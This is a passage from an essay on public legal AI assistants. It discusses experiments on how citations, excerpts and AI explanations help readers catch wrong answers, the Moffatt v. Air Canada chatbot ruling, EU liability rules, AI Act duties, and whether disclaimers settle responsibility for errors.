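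Placing sources beside the statements they support can help with that. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four displays in an experiment with 372 people, who wrote short essays with the help of a chatbot:

- a list that opens at the click of a button
- a list at the end of each answer
- a card that appears when the user hovers over a citation
- a sidebar that shows each source level with the sentence that cites it

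The hover card made it easy to check sources while working. The sidebar worked best when answers had many citations. In that case, its users scored higher on critical thinking and on combining evidence. However, every participant had to cite at least four sources, so the experiment does not show which display would lead a casual reader to check them. A sidebar also needs a wide screen, which phones don't have.

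A third option is to quote the source. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts were easier to check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured whether excerpts help. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three popular science articles and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

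| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy are not significant, but the share of errors people caught varied widely. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the averages imply that readers caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the AI explanation. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify the answers, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. They also excluded people who hardly opened the supporting material, so the figures apply to readers who check.

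*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets a reader split a sentence into separate claims and see excerpts that support or contradict each one. A legal assistant could similarly show an exception beside the rule it limits.

None of these studies tested the effect of showing a version date. A short note such as "wording in force on 5 December 2026" would let an official or an adviser spot an outdated text quickly. It would help a lay reader less, since she may not know that the law has changed. The date must be one on which the wording was in force, not the day the system downloaded it.

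### A readable answer and the text of the law

In user research by the Government Digital Service (2026), people valued being able to ask questions in plain English and getting a clear starting point without feeling overwhelmed. Legislation rarely offers plain English or a clear starting point. For example, Article 8(2) of the patients' rights directive doesn't name the operations it covers.

Irons and colleagues chose articles that non-experts could read, so quoting a directive would probably help lay readers less than their results suggest. Showing the paragraphs also worked slightly less well than showing the full article for answers that combined several points, as many legal answers do, though the difference was not significant.

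Still, the assistant should quote the provision even if the woman can't follow it, because the official at her insurer can, and she needs the provision to argue her case. The assistant could give a plain answer first, then the paragraph with the relevant words highlighted, and then a note on what depends on national law.

The plain answer remains the weak point because a fluent explanation can make readers less critical. For provisions that many people ask about, lawyers could write the explanation once and review it after each amendment. RTR already does similar work by hand on cross-references.

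### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a wrong answer from a chatbot that linked to the correct policy. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt did not read that page, according to the law firm Lerners.

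Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, Information Age reports. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal also held that consumers cannot be expected to check one part of a website against another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

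The correct link therefore did not protect the airline, which should worry any operator that treats links as its main safeguard. But this was a private dispute under Canadian law, decided by a tribunal that is not a court. Air Canada also controlled the refund as well as giving the wrong information, whereas in the healthcare example a ministry or an EU body might run the assistant while an insurer decides on reimbursement. A wrong answer would not normally oblige the insurer to pay, so the woman would have to claim her loss from the operator.

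### Claims against public bodies in Europe

The law firm CMS describes a German ruling of May 2026 against a private company whose chatbot had made false statements about medical specialist titles. The claimant sued under unfair competition law to have the statements prohibited, not to obtain compensation for someone who had relied on them. It is unclear whether any European court or ombudsman has yet decided a case about reliance on a public body's chatbot.

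For now, the best guide is the general rules on wrong official information, which make it hard for a claimant to succeed. Under Article 340 TFEU, the EU must make good damage that its institutions cause. The Court of Justice requires a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, and a direct link between the breach and the loss. A person can sometimes hold an authority to a precise and unconditional assurance, but a chatbot's answer with a warning beneath it would rarely count as one. Even a precise and unconditional assurance generally does not bind the authority if it contradicts the law.

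National law governs claims against ministries and public insurers, so the rules differ between countries. A complaint to an ombudsman may be easier than a lawsuit, because an ombudsman can find poor administration without proof of legal liability. However, ombudsmen can usually only recommend a remedy, not order one.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 50(1) of the AI Act sets out the main duty that applies to a public legal assistant. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as the Publications Office of the EU quotes the article in its notice on Publio. Article 50(2) also requires generated text to be marked in a form that software can detect.

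Article 50 does not require an assistant to answer correctly, rely on current law or cite sources. An assistant could disclose that it is an AI, wrongly tell the woman that she needs no authorisation, cite nothing, and still comply.

Stricter duties apply if the system is high-risk, which for legal assistants mainly depends on the intended use. Annex III of the Act lists two uses that come close:

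- helping courts, or bodies that settle disputes out of court, to research and interpret the law and apply it to facts
- helping public authorities to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare

An assistant that explains Article 8(2) to the public normally falls outside both. Similar software could be high-risk if a provider offered it to judges for preparing rulings, or to a public health insurer for assessing claims. An assistant that asks for the woman's diagnosis and insurance details and tells her whether she qualifies is harder to classify. If the authority used that result in its decision, the system would probably fall under Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people.

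The Publications Office also says Publio is not high-risk because it generates no new content and does not manipulate users' choices. The conclusion seems right, but the first part of the reason would no longer hold if Publio started to write answers. Such a version would probably still not be high-risk under the test of intended use.

If the assistant were classed as high-risk, Article 15 of the EU AI Act would require it to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, though for Annex III systems this duty would apply only from December 2027. Even then, the Act would not require the assistant to cite the provision behind an answer.

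### Whether a disclaimer settles responsibility

Official assistants commonly carry a warning that their answers have no legal force, as RTR's does. There is a reasonable case for letting the user bear the risk of errors after such a warning. The warning is true, because only the law binds the insurer. The user also has facts that the assistant lacks, such as her other income in a tax question. And if public bodies had to pay for every mistake, they might withdraw their assistants or limit them to vague answers, which would leave many people with worse information.

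UK practice largely follows this view. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users to double-check answers. The human review entry in DSIT's official record of the pilot version refers to users checking the linked pages. LITRG, the tax group that found errors in the chatbot's answers, reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for complying with the rules.

The opposing argument is that a publisher can be careless even when its answer is not legally binding. A leaflet has no legal force either, but an authority that prints the wrong deadline in one has still made a mistake. The operator chooses the sources, runs the tests and can correct an error for everyone at once. A user can only check her own answer, and she is probably using the assistant because she finds the official texts hard to read.

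Warnings also work less well than this division of responsibility assumes. In the 2024 research by the Government Digital Service, some people believed that answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Even after the team improved the introduction, just over 20% of participants did not understand that answers could be inaccurate. In a November 2023 trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2024), every chatbot design raised people's trust in AI, and mentioning the risks of AI in one of them had no effect on that trust. The trial measured trust in AI in general, so a warning might still make people treat a particular answer with more care.

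On balance, a disclaimer establishes that the answer is not law, but it does not settle who should bear the loss if the answer is wrong. It is fair for the user to bear a loss caused by facts she did not provide. It is much harder to justify making her bear one caused by an outdated provision or a citation that does not support the answer, since the operator could have tested for both. Courts may not make this distinction, but a public body could do so voluntarily, for example by correcting the record and waiving a penalty that its assistant caused.

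Any complaint will depend on proof of what the assistant wrote. LITRG advises users to take screenshots. An operator could instead offer a download with the question, the answer, the time, and the wording and version of each provision the system used. The woman could then show her insurer the provision, and if the assistant had misreported it, she could show the operator the error.
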